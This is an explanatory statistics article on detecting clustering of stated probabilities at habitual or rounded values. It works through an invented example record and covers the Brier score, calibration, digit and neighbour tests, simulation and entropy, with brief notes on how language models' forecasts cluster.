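# Testing whether a forecaster's stated probabilities cluster around habitual values

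## What clustering in a forecast record looks like and what can cause it

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70 percent chance that a government falls before the summer. People and computer programs that make many forecasts tend to reuse a few numbers, such as 5, 50, 75 and 95. Statisticians can test a record of forecasts for this clustering. The tests matter because a number stated out of habit carries less information than it seems to, although a forecast that has only been rounded may keep nearly all of its information.

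A forecaster's *stated probability* is the number they publish. Clusters are hard to interpret mostly because this number can differ from what the forecaster believes, and only the published number is visible.

The Good Judgment Project, a research team, recruited volunteers for a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, and their forecasts clustered clearly at multiples of five. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, plotted 888,328 of these forecasts as a histogram. Multiples of ten made up 49 percent of them and the other multiples of five another 25 percent. If the volunteers had used the scale evenly, multiples of five would have made up only about a fifth of the forecasts, since they are 21 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100.

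Some of this clustering may not be rounding. About 19 percent of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100, which leaves roughly 30 percent for the tens in between. A volunteer who answers 100 a few days before a question closes, when newspapers have already reported the result, may be right. The histogram also pools 1,832 people, so it can't show whether most of them rounded most of the time or some always rounded and others never did.

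### Heaps, grids, habitual values and comfort zones

A *heap* is a value that a forecaster states more often than the frequencies of the neighboring values would suggest. *Rounding and heaping in non-software estimates* (2022) traces the word, which is older than the study of forecasts, to about 1940. A measure of the same pattern in reported ages dates from 1919.

A *rounding grid* is the evenly spaced set of values to which a forecaster rounds, such as multiples of 5 percent. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) describes rounding as reporting one value whenever a real number lies in an interval. For example, a forecaster who rounds to multiples of 5 percent reports 75 percent for any belief between 72.5 and 77.5 percent.

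A *habitual value* is one that a forecaster favours more than rounding to a grid explains. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) reports a possible example from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. When people were asked for the chance that they would live to 75, 25 and 75 together made up 8.2 percent of answers, while 35, 45, 55 and 65 together made up 1.0 percent. On average, 25 and 75 were each about sixteen times as common as each of the other four values. Rounding to the nearest 5 would not produce such a gap unless people's beliefs were oddly bunched. But some people round to the nearest 25, which could produce the gap even if they had no particular preference for 75.

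A *comfort zone* is a narrow range of probabilities that a forecaster stays within even when the evidence supports a probability outside it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models' forecasts with prices on prediction markets, where traders bet on events, for outcomes that occurred. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, had the market data in its prompt but rarely gave probabilities close to certainty, even when the market prices were.

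These patterns often occur together, but each can occur without the others. A forecaster who rounds everything to the nearest five, and whose forecasts spread evenly from 5 to 95, produces a grid on which no value stands above the next. (Counted in single percents, every multiple of five is a heap, because neighbours such as 74 and 76 are empty, so an analyst has to decide which neighbours to compare.) Someone who forecasts dice games to the nearest percent will have a heap at 17 if many of the games have one-in-six odds, even without a grid or a habit. A habit can also leave no visible heap. If a forecaster uses every whole percent but falls back on 72 whenever an event feels likely, and few of the questions have true chances near 72, the extra 72s may only fill a dip and leave the histogram smooth. A person who states every number between 35 and 65 equally often, including for events that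 are all but certain, has a comfort zone but no grid or heaps.

### Rival causes

The same tall bar in a histogram can have very different origins. What separates them is what else each one predicts.

The most innocent explanation for clustering is that round numbers are easier to say. A forecaster who believes the chance is 73 percent says 75, and the listener loses little. If so, the forecaster still has a more precise belief, so asking for the exact figure should produce a slightly more accurate forecast, and no stated number should differ from the belief by more than half the rounding interval. Sometimes an institution does the rounding. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, note that the US National Weather Service and The Weather Channel give the chance of rain in steps of ten percentage points, while the commercial provider CustomWeather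 uses steps of one. The National Weather Service also does not display a 0 percent chance and seldom displays 10 percent. A shortage of 10 percent forecasts in its published record therefore reflects its display rules rather than a trait of its forecasters.

A forecaster who cannot tell a 73 percent chance from a 75 percent chance will also produce the same grid. Such a forecaster has no finer belief to report, so asking for more digits adds noise. If that is the cause, rounding the forecasts more coarsely should reduce their accuracy little or not at all, as long as the rounding is no coarser than the differences the forecaster can distinguish. The grid should also get coarser on unfamiliar subjects.

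One way to choose between these explanations is to ask people why they gave round numbers. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, asked 2,174 German households that had assigned probabilities to ranges of future inflation and had used at least one multiple of five. Of these, 24 percent said they wanted to simplify their answer and 14 percent said they were uncertain about it. The most common reply, given by 41 percent, was that the round values were what they actually expected. This fits neither explanation and suggests that the beliefs themselves were round numbers. Self-reports are weak evidence about mental processes, and a reason for caution here is that households that cited uncertainty did not, on average, spread their probabilities over a wider range of inflation rates than the other rounders did.

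Fifty percent needs separate treatment because "fifty-fifty" in ordinary speech can mean "I don't know". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, start from the hypothesis that an answer of 50 is more likely than other answers to reflect not knowing the probability. If so, forecasts should cluster at exactly 50, with very few at 45 or 55, and the cluster should be larger on obscure topics. Events forecast at 50% need not happen half the time.

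Some forecasters instead favour a number that feels safe. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, report that language models often answer 95 percent even when the outcome is certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that when language models rated their confidence in answers to test questions, each model's three most frequent values made up between 78 and 92 percent of its ratings. A safe number should recur across topics and stay the same when the evidence changes. The events it is assigned to should vary in likelihood, with some nearly certain and others much less so.

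Incentives can also favour a particular value. *this one quick trick will allow you to become a star forecaster* (2020) quotes the economist Dario Perkins on one version, "the 40% rule". A pundit who gives a dramatic event a 40 percent chance gets clients' attention because the figure is well above everyone else's, but faces little complaint if the event doesn't happen because the figure is below even odds. Justin Lahart had described the same tactic in 2010. This is satire rather than data, but it implies that the cluster should shrink when the forecaster answers in private or earns money for accuracy. A cluster at 40 percent isn't enough to show that a forecaster is using the tactic. One reader of the post pointed out that the traditional format for airport weather forecasts allows only two probabilities, 30 and 40 percent, so a cluster at 40 in those forecasts comes from the format rather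 than a wish for fame.

The remaining possible cause is the *question mix*, meaning the set of questions the forecaster faced. If the true chances of those events are bunched, the stated probabilities can cluster without any rounding or habit. Similarly, smokers asked how many cigarettes they smoke a day mostly give round numbers. *Rounding and heaping in non-software estimates* suggests that many of them may be reporting accurately, because they smoke a packet a day and packets hold a round number of cigarettes.

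*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked the channel's forecasts for nine days ahead. Rain followed between 12 and 32 percent of the time, whatever the forecast had been, so the forecasts would have had to stay inside that range to match what happened. A well-calibrated record at that distance would therefore look just like a comfort zone. The channel's actual record included 2,306 forecasts of 60 percent and only 105 of 50 percent. Human forecasters there rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead, so the cluster at 60 percent came from computer guidance. If the mix of questions causes a cluster, other competent forecasters who answer the same questions should cluster in the same place, the cluster should move when the questions change, and the events should happen about as often as the stated probability implies.

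Nothing stops several causes from operating at once. A person can round to fives, say 50 when ignorant and also lean on 75.

### The Brier score, calibration and resolution

Many of these predictions concern accuracy. The usual measure for yes/no questions is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

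$N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the stated probability written as a fraction, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a 60 percent forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2018. If he had lost it, the forecast would have scored (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. He stayed in office, so it scored (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

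The Brier score is what statisticians call a strictly proper scoring rule. As Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain, this means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. The penalty for stating something else is easy to work out. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is what the misstatement adds to the expected score. A forecaster who rounds a correct 73 percent to 75 adds 0.02², or 0.0004. Rounding to the nearest five adds at most 0.025², about 0.0006, per forecast. A pundit who correctly believes 10 percent but says 40 adds 0.3², or 0.09, which doubles the expected score from 0.09 to 0.18. Rounding to the nearest five is therefore usually harmless, but a strong attachment to one number may not be.

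Calibration and resolution are separate measures of how well a forecaster does. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent probability, about 70 percent of them occur. *Resolution* is how much the actual frequency of events differs across the forecaster's stated probabilities.

Foster and Hart show the difference with an artificial climate in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days, and has a Brier score of 0. Another says 50 percent every day. Over any even number of days, the second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of them, but has a Brier score of 0.25. The second forecaster's probabilities match the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, but don't distinguish wet days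 from dry ones.

Rain fell in about 21 percent of the periods that Bickel and Kim studied. A forecaster who had said 21 percent every time would have been calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.17 and no resolution. A record that contains only one value is as clustered as possible, but it can still pass a calibration check.

Forecasts can also be poorly calibrated and still have good resolution. Suppose a forecaster in the artificial climate says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days. The Brier score is 0.0625, all of it due to poor calibration. The forecaster uses only two values, but they separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly, and a listener who has noticed the pattern can read 75 as "rain".

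### An example record

The tests are easier to follow with a small example. Suppose one forecaster has answered 200 yes/no questions, always in whole percents from 1 to 99. This invented *example record* breaks down as follows.

| Stated probability (percent) | Number of forecasts | Average per value |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 15 |
| 75 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 15 | 15 |
| The 16 other multiples of five | 60 | 3.75 |
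| The 80 remaining values | 50 | about 0.6 |

Multiples of five account for 150 of the 200 forecasts, or 75 percent, which is close to the share in the Good Judgment Project and looks like ordinary rounding. But 60 of the forecasts are at 75, compared with 15 each at 70 and 80. Beliefs rounded to the nearest five come from equally wide intervals around each of these values, so rounding alone would produce this pattern only if the forecaster's beliefs were already concentrated between 72.5 and 77.5. They might be, if the forecaster has faced dozens of similar questions that each had about a three in four chance. Alternatively, the forecaster may say 75 whenever something seems likely.

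Counting cannot decide between those two stories, and an analyst who wants to go further needs other evidence.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | The same question about the 60 forecasts at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| The stated probabilities alone | Does the record contain more heaping than a smooth spread of numbers, or a plain rounding grid, would produce? | Is 60 too many, given 15 at 70 and 15 at 80? |
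| One person's answers across many questions | How coarsely does this person round, and does the same value return whatever the topic? | Does 75 turn up equally often for elections, prices and wars? |
| The outcomes | Do the stated numbers match what happened, and do they separate likely events from unlikely ones? | Did about 45 of the 60 events happen, and could anyone have told which ones were likelier? |
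| An experiment | Does the number move when the researcher changes the response scale or the evidence? | Does the forecaster still say 75 after strong news in either direction? |

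## Tests that need only the stated probabilities

A test for clustering compares a forecaster's stated probabilities with a *null model*, a description of how the numbers would look without clustering. If the null model includes no rounding, nearly everyone who answers in round numbers will fail the test. To show that a forecaster favours a single value such as 75, an analyst needs a null model in which the forecaster already rounds.

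Several of the tests give their result as a *z-score*, which is the gap between the observed and expected counts divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures the typical size of chance variation, and chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about one time in twenty.

### The share of multiples of five

The simplest test compares the share of multiples of five with the fifth that even use of the scale would give. If $N$ is the number of forecasts and $n_5$ is the number at multiples of five, then

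$$z = \frac{n_5 - N/5}{\sqrt{N \times 0.2 \times 0.8}}$$

In the example record, $N$ is 200 and $n_5$ is 150. The expected count is 40 and the standard deviation is 5.66, so $z$ is about 19, though the forecaster's rounding is obvious without a test.

Census statisticians have made the same comparison for a century, because people asked their age tend to give a number ending in 0 or 5. *Rounding and heaping in non-software estimates* quotes the 1919 definition of their measure, the Whipple index. It is the number of people who report an age that is a multiple of five, as a percentage of one-fifth of everyone aged 23 to 62:

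$$W = 100 \times \frac{n_5}{N/5}$$

A value of 100 means no preference for multiples of five, and 500 means that everybody reported such a multiple. The example record has an index of 375. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts have an index of about 370, or about 340 without the forecasts of exactly 0 and 100.

The age range runs from 23 to 62 because exactly eight of those forty ages are multiples of five, so an even spread would put exactly one-fifth of the ages on multiples of five. Whole percentages from 3 to 97 have the same property, with 19 multiples of five among 95 values.

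The index is unreliable when the numbers cover a narrow range, and *Rounding and heaping in non-software estimates* gives the example of values between one and twenty. Forecasts often cover a narrow range. Someone who spreads their forecasts evenly over the whole percentages from 70 to 80 uses three multiples of five among eleven values, which gives an index of 136 without any rounding. Someone who assesses only remote risks, and answers 1, 2, 3 or 4 percent, has an index of 0. The index also ignores which multiples of five a forecaster uses. Someone who says 75 percent every time has an index of 500, and so does someone who spreads forecasts evenly from 5 to 95 percent in steps of five.

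### Last digits

A slightly more general test looks at all ten final digits. If each is equally likely, 200 forecasts should contain about 20 ending in each digit. The chi-squared statistic adds up the departures from that:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \frac{(O_d - E_d)^2}{E_d}$$

$O_d$ is the observed number of forecasts ending in digit $d$, and $E_d$ is the expected number. When the digits are equally likely, the statistic exceeds 16.9 5 percent of the time. In the example record, 150 forecasts end in 0 or 5 and 50 end in the other eight digits, so the statistic is at least 378 however the forecasts divide within those two groups.

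The test can detect preferences for numbers other than fives, such as those ending in 2 or 8. Its weakness is that it assumes final digits in honest data are equally common. Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, used the test on cell counts from a radiation biology laboratory and explained how to check this assumption first. An analyst can derive equal digit frequencies from a probability model of the data, simulate data from such a model and look at the digits, or examine data of the same type that nobody doubts. Pitt and Hill compared the counts of the researcher they suspected with those of nine colleagues who used the same or similar methods, and found that only the suspected researcher's final digits were uneven.

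In a cell count of 347, the 7 is an accident. The last digit of a probability is often meaningful, especially close to 0 and 100, where the difference between 1 percent and 4 percent is a fourfold difference in risk. Suppose that half of a forecaster's 200 questions concern remote events, and the answers to these spread evenly over 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent. The other 100 answers use all ten digits equally. The digits 1 to 4 then occur 35 times each and the other six occur 10 times each, which gives a chi-squared statistic of 75. This forecaster has never rounded anything beyond the nearest percent but fails the test badly. (The Whipple index for the same record is 50, as if the forecaster disliked round numbers.)

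Tests of final digits work better without the ends of the scale. Each final digit occurs exactly eight times among the whole percentages from 10 to 89, so the digits will be nearly equally common if the distribution of a forecaster's beliefs changes slowly across that range. But a forecaster whose beliefs mostly fall within a few points of 72 will still produce too many 1s, 2s and 3s, even without any habit.

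Comparing first digits with Benford's law is not a useful test for stated probabilities. Fraud investigators often use the law, according to which about 30 percent of the numbers in many natural data sets begin with 1 and only about 5 percent with 9. But Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, point out that the law tends to fail for data confined to a finite range, and percentages run only from 0 to 100. A forecaster who used every whole percentage from 1 to 99 equally often would begin one-ninth of the forecasts with each digit, and so would depart from Benford's law without favoring any value.

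### Comparing a value with its neighbours

None of this bears on the 60 forecasts at 75, because a null model without rounding is already hopeless for this record. A better one lets the forecaster round every belief to the nearest five. Forecasts of 70, 75 and 80 then come from three adjoining intervals of belief, each five points wide. If the number of beliefs rises or falls in a straight line across all three, the middle interval contains the average of the other two, which is a third of the total. Write $m$ for the number of forecasts at the three values together and $n_v$ for the number at the middle one:

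$$z = \frac{n_v - m/3}{\sqrt{m \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}}}$$

In the example record, $m$ is 90, so 30 forecasts should be at 75, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. There are actually 60, so $z$ is about 6.7. Rounding to fives can't explain the excess by itself.

The test assumes a straight line, which would be wrong if beliefs peaked in the middle interval. For a count of 60 out of 90 to be within the ordinary range of chance, that interval would need to contain about 58 percent of these beliefs, nearly three times as many as either neighbour. That is a steep peak for a range of fifteen percentage points, although the mix of questions could produce it.

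Mixed rounding causes more trouble. In the Good Judgment Project's data, multiples of ten were almost twice as common as the other multiples of five, presumably because some people round to tens. An analyst who compared 70 with 65 and 75 in such a record would find a heap even if nobody particularly liked 70. Comparing tens with tens and odd multiples of five with each other is safer, so that 70 goes with 60 and 80, and 75 with 65 and 85. In the example record, rounding to tens moves forecasts from 75 to 70 and 80, so the result of 6.7 is, if anything, too low.

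Rounding to the nearest 25 is harder to rule out because it turns nearby probabilities into 75. It should also produce a heap at 25, as it may have done in the Health and Retirement Study. The example record has no known heap at 25, but a forecaster who rarely assessed unlikely events would have had few beliefs to round to 25.

In *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, Frandsen (2017) developed a formal test related to this comparison for data in whole units. If the underlying frequencies are smooth enough, the count at a single value has a known distribution, and a count far outside it suggests manipulation. Frandsen applied the test to American votes on whether to unionize. Close results leaned towards employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs these votes, and towards unions otherwise.

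### Bunching at a threshold

Economists and psychologists have more experience with a slightly different pattern, in which numbers collect on the favourable side of a threshold. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and by convention a result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If researchers adjust their analyses until the p-value falls below 0.05, which is known as p-hacking, published p-values should bunch just below that threshold.

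A *caliper test* counts the results in two narrow bands of equal width, one on either side of the threshold. If the density is smooth, each band should hold about half of those results. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) describes the same calculation for a research method that compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as a pass mark. In its example, 53 of 100 observations fall on one side. If each observation were equally likely to fall on either side, an imbalance at least that large would occur about 62 percent of the time, so there is no sign of manipulation.

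The *density-discontinuity test* uses more of the data. It estimates the height of the distribution at the threshold separately from the left and from the right, and checks whether the two estimates differ. McCrary introduced the test in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* and found no jump in popular elections to the US House of Representatives, where nobody can control the margin precisely. The test did show a jump in roll-call votes inside the House, where party leaders can estimate the vote count beforehand.

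Both tests could apply to forecasts if a particular level mattered, for instance if a company had to act once its estimate of some danger reached 10 percent. They don't suit a heap at 75 percent, because a forecaster who likes 75 uses it in place of numbers both above and below it, and neither side is favourable.

Rounding can badly distort the results of these tests. In *Detecting p-hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2021) reanalysed about 50,000 statistical tests from leading economics journals. A rounded test statistic of exactly 2 appeared 427 times, which created a cluster of p-values at 0.046, just under the 0.05 threshold. They found evidence of p-hacking with four of their six tests on the raw data, but with none after adding small random amounts to undo the rounding.

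Elliott and colleagues saw the same thing in p-values collected by computer from papers in six other fields. With the rounded p-values, the density-discontinuity test detected a jump at 0.05 in four fields. After they added to each p-value a random amount of up to half a unit in the last decimal place, the test detected a jump in only one. They consider the test poorly suited to such data because some jumps created by rounding remain after the noise is added.

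An analyst could treat forecasts the same way by replacing each 75 with a random number between 72.5 and 77.5. This spreads the heap over the beliefs that might have produced it, but it adds no information. The analyst would still have to check whether that interval holds more forecasts than the ones beside it, and the neighbour comparison does that without random numbers.

Cerqueti and Ventura note that the usual density tests for thresholds assume a continuous scale, although most real scores come in steps. In *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs*, Barreca, Lindo and Waddell (2011) found in simulations that the standard checks are poor at detecting the problems that heaped data cause.

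Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, handles rounding differently, by calculating the most that it could have changed the test statistic and counting a result only if it is larger than that. The paper also shows that a smooth histogram does not rule out p-hacking. Suppose that researchers run every analysis twice and report the larger result. Faridani proves that, if the true effects vary smoothly enough, the published results will have exactly the distribution that honest researchers studying larger effects would have produced. No test of the histogram can separate the two cases, however much data there is. A similar problem arises with forecasts. Someone who adds eight points to every belief between 20 and 80 percent is badly biased, but most of the histogram keeps its shape and moves eight points higher.

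### Simulated records

The neighbour comparison is also flawed because the analyst picked 75 after seeing that it was the tallest bar. The tallest bar in any record is likely to look unusual. If an analyst runs independent checks on 19 multiples of five, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 62 percent.

Simulation deals with this by repeating the search on records that contain no habit:

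1. Choose the values to compare, such as the 19 multiples of five, and fit a smooth curve to their counts.
2. Draw an artificial record of the same size from the curve.
3. Fit a new curve to the artificial record, and note the largest excess over it anywhere on the scale, measured in standard deviations.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times, and see how often the largest artificial excess is at least as big as the real one.

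If $B$ is the number of artificial records and $b$ of them match or beat the real record, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

The analyst also takes the single worst value from each artificial record, so the result allows for the search. As a rough guide, the largest of 19 excesses passes 2.8 standard deviations in about one record in twenty, compared with 1.6 for a single value named in advance. The true limit is higher where the expected counts are only three or four, as they are across most of the example record, which is a good reason to simulate instead of using a formula. The heap at 75 is so large that these adjustments don't change the conclusion. Under the straight-line assumption, the chance of 60 or more out of 90 is about one in ten billion, or about two in a billion after multiplying by 19 to allow for the search.

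The best worked precedent comes from research on election fraud. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, reasoned that officials who invent results will aim for round percentages. For each of seven Russian federal elections between 2000 and 2012, all with more than 90,000 polling stations, they counted the stations where either the turnout or the winner's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole percentage. Because they included every whole percentage, they did not have to decide which numbers people find round.

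Simple arithmetic gives the wrong expected count for small stations. If a number has a one in ten chance of being that close to a whole percentage, about 19 percent of stations should qualify on at least one of the two measures. But at a station with exactly 100 registered voters, every possible turnout is a whole percentage.

Kobak and colleagues therefore simulated each election 10,000 times. In each simulation, every registered voter at a station turned out with probability equal to the station's actual turnout, and every ballot went to the winner with probability equal to the winner's actual share there. The counts for 2000 and 2003 were well inside the simulated range. From 2004 onwards, the real count was higher than in any simulation, by around 1,000 stations in most years and nearly 2,000 in 2008.

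The study is persuasive because its controls rule out several innocent explanations. Kobak and colleagues found no excess at half percentages, such as 72.5, or at whole percentages in elections in Spain, Germany and Poland. The excess in Russia barely shrank when they dropped stations whose vote counts ended in zero, so tired officials rounding their counts weren't the cause. Nearly all of it came from 15 of the country's 83 regions. The same controls are fairly easy to apply to forecasts. An analyst who finds too many forecasts at 75 can run the same procedure on 72 or 78, where no excess should appear, and on other forecasters.

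In the election test, the null model is smooth because voting is random. Simulated turnout at a station with 1,000 voters and 60 percent turnout varies by about 1.5 points from run to run, which is enough to blur any spike at exactly 60. A forecast of 75 percent is not a tally of votes, so the analyst has to choose a smooth curve for the null model instead.

The measured size of a heap depends on how the smooth curve is calculated. In the example record, the count at 75 is 60. If the curve at each value is the average of the counts there and at the two neighbouring values, its height at 75 is 30 and the excess is 30. If the average leaves out the value being examined, the height is 15 and the excess is 45. A curve flexible enough to follow every bump will hide every heap, and a very stiff one will make heaps appear wherever the forecaster's beliefs are actually bunched. It is therefore sensible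 to report the result for several degrees of smoothing.

The null model can also include more than one rounding rule. Crawford, Weiss and Suchard (2015), in *Sex, Lies and Self-Reported Counts*, modelled surveys in which people report how many sexual partners they have had. The approach separates the true number $x$ from the reported number $y$:

$$P(y) = \sum_x g(y \mid x)\, f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is how common the true number $x$ is, and $g(y \mid x)$ is the probability that someone whose true number is $x$ reports $y$. In their model, people tend to report small numbers exactly, larger ones to the nearest 5 or 10, and the largest to the nearest 50 or 100. People can also misremember, so a true 93 may come out as 99 or 101.

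For forecasts, $f$ would be a smooth curve of beliefs and $g$ a mixture of rounding to 1, 5, 10 and 25 percent. An excess at 75 that this mixture can't explain is much better evidence of a habit than one that rounding to fives alone can't explain. But a tall bar at 75 may come from many beliefs near 75 ($f$) or a strong tendency to report 75 ($g$), and a flexible enough version of either will fit the counts.

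*Number-Bunching* (Simonsohn, 2019) tests for excessive repetition without drawing a curve. The data came from an experiment in which researchers weighed the hand sanitizer that factory workers used, to a hundredth of a gram, and some weights recurred suspiciously often. Simonsohn split each weight into whole grams and decimals, then shuffled the decimals among the observations. Shuffling keeps the overall spread of weights and how often each decimal appears, and breaks only the link between whole grams and decimals. Repetition as heavy as in the real data occurred in 23 of 10,000 shuffles for one study and in fewer than one in a million for another. The experiment's first two authors asked the journal to retract the paper.

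An analyst can shuffle the final digits of forecasts in the same way. Shuffling preserves the forecaster's overall preference for 0s and 5s, so it tests whether forecasts in the seventies end in 5 more often than that preference would produce. In the example record, about 80 forecasts are in the seventies and about 94 end in 5, if the smaller counts are spread evenly. Shuffling would put about 38 forecasts at 75, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the actual 60 is more than six standard deviations above that. The method requires the last digit to be unrelated to the rest of the number. Simonsohn could defend that assumption for hundredths of a gram, but it is doubtful for percentages near 0 and 100, where people who otherwise use multiples of five may switch to 1, 2, 98 and 99.

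### Distinct values, top shares and entropy

Some measures describe how concentrated a whole record is without naming any value in advance. The simplest are the number of distinct values that the forecaster used and the share of forecasts at the three most common ones. Simonsohn's measure is the *average frequency*. If value $i$ appears $f_i$ times,

$$\text{average frequency} = \frac{\sum_i f_i^2}{\sum_i f_i}$$

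For the three numbers 11, 15 and 15, the average number of times an observation's value appears in the data is (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or 1.67.

Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, measures how unpredictable the next number is, in bits. If $p_i$ is the share of forecasts at value $i$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a forecaster's stated probabilities is 0 bits if they always give the same number, 4.25 bits if they use the 19 multiples of five from 5 to 95 equally often, and 6.63 bits if they use all 99 whole percentages from 1 to 99 equally often.

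The table compares the example record with what two imaginary forecasters would average over 200 forecasts. One picks at random from all 99 values and the other from the 19 multiples of five. The smaller counts in the example record are assumed to be spread as evenly as possible.

| Measure | Random over 99 values | Random over 19 multiples of five | Example record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct values used | 86 | 19 | 69 |
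| Share of the top three values | about 9% | about 23% | 45% |
| Average frequency | 3.0 | 11.5 | 21.6 |
| Entropy (bits) | 6.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The measures disagree about the example record. It is the most concentrated of the three records by its top three values and by average frequency, because both measures are sensitive to a single very common value. It is less concentrated than plain rounding by entropy, because the 50 forecasts scattered over unusual values affect entropy more than the most common value does. Simonsohn found that average frequency and entropy were highly correlated in simulations, but they can disagree when a record combines a strong favourite with many unusual values. They agree again when only the multiples of five are counted, since those 150 forecasts have an entropy of about 3.3 bits, against a maximum of 4.25.

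All of these measures depend on the number of forecasts. The entropy of $n$ forecasts is highest when every number is different. Each number then has a share of $1/n$, and the entropy is $\log_2 n$, so twenty forecasts can't exceed 4.32 bits and eight can't exceed 3. A short record from someone who never rounds may therefore have the same entropy as a long record from someone who rounds everything to fives. Even below this maximum, small samples give figures that are too low. A forecaster who chooses at random from all 99 values averages about 6.2 bits over 200 forecasts but about 4.1 over 20.

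Comparisons between forecasters, or between two language models, should use equal numbers of forecasts. If one record is longer, the analyst can repeatedly draw random subsets of it that match the length of the shorter one. This also applies when comparing the number of distinct values, because random picks repeat some values by chance, and 20 picks from 99 values yield only about 18 different ones.

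### Why tests for continuous data fail on rounded forecasts

Several general tests of a distribution's shape, available in statistical software, seem suited to the problem. One is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the cumulative share of forecasts (the proportion at or below each value) with that of a chosen smooth curve. Its statistic $D$ is the largest vertical gap between the two. With $n$ forecasts, a gap above roughly $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ is significant at the 5 percent level.

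If rounding puts a share $h$ of the forecasts at one value, the cumulative share jumps by $h$ there. A continuous curve has no jumps, so it must miss either the bottom or the top of the step by at least $h/2$. This gap doesn't shrink as the number of forecasts grows, but the gap needed for significance does, so with enough forecasts the test rejects every continuous curve.

If a forecaster uses 19 multiples of five equally often, each step is 1/19 and the gap is at least 0.026, so rejection is certain by about 2,700 forecasts. If the only rounding is to whole percentages, rejection is certain by about 73,000. The Good Judgment Project collected more than ten times that many forecasts, so its record would have failed the test even if every volunteer had used the whole scale evenly.

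Hartigan's dip test has the same weakness. It checks whether data have more than one hump by measuring their distance from the closest single-peaked distribution. The cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution can jump only at its peak, so forecasts rounded to a grid with many steps will fail the test once the record is long enough. Even without rounding, a significant dip would be weak evidence of habit, because a good forecaster with plenty of information will often have one hump near 0 and another near 100.

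An analyst can fix both tests by making the null model as coarse as the data. This means drawing artificial beliefs from the smooth curve, rounding them to the forecaster's grid, computing $D$ or the dip for each rounded record, and comparing the real statistic with those values. The analyst could instead add random noise to undo the rounding, but the result may change with the random numbers.

### Repeated and related forecasts

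Every formula above treats the forecasts as independent, but they rarely are. A forecaster may answer the same question a dozen times in a year. If the answer stays at 75, the record contains twelve forecasts at 75 that reflect one judgment.

Suppose that the 200 forecasts in the example record are really 50 judgments, each of which the forecaster entered four times without a change. The counts in the neighbour comparison then shrink by a factor of four, and the z-score halves from 6.7 to about 3.4. This is still significant for a value chosen in advance, but much less so after a search through 19 values.

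Questions can also be related. If ten questions ask whether a party will win in ten similar districts, the right probability may be about the same for all ten, and a forecaster who misjudges the party will shift all ten probabilities in the same direction.

Elliott and colleagues had the same difficulty, since one economics paper may contain dozens of p-values from the same data. For some tests they used a standard error formula that allows results within a paper to be correlated. They also ran all the tests on one randomly chosen p-value per paper. This second method avoids the problem but discards much of the data. In medicine and health it cut about 353,000 p-values to 57,000. In the economics data, the evidence of p-hacking in the raw numbers disappeared, which Elliott and colleagues suggest may be because the tests are too weak for samples of that size.

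With forecasts, the equivalent is to keep one forecast per question, either the first or one chosen at random. Resampling by question discards less data. The analyst draws questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original record, and includes all of a question's forecasts each time it is drawn. The analyst then recomputes the measure, for example the share of forecasts at 75, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives a range for the forecaster's underlying tendency. If the questions come in families, such as the ten districts, the analyst should draw whole families.

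Resampling gives an unreliable range when there are only eight or ten questions, because the artificial records reuse the same few judgments. It also distorts entropy and the number of distinct values. A resampled record repeats some questions and omits others, so it is nearly always more repetitive than the original. For those two measures, it is better to keep one forecast per question and simulate the null model at that sample size.

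### Narrow ranges

None of these tests can detect a comfort zone, a range of probabilities that a forecaster habitually stays within. If a forecaster uses every number between 35 and 65 percent equally often, no single value stands out. The forecaster may be unwilling to commit, or the questions may really have been close to even. A test that treated every narrow range as a fault would also flag a well-calibrated record of rain forecasts made nine days ahead.

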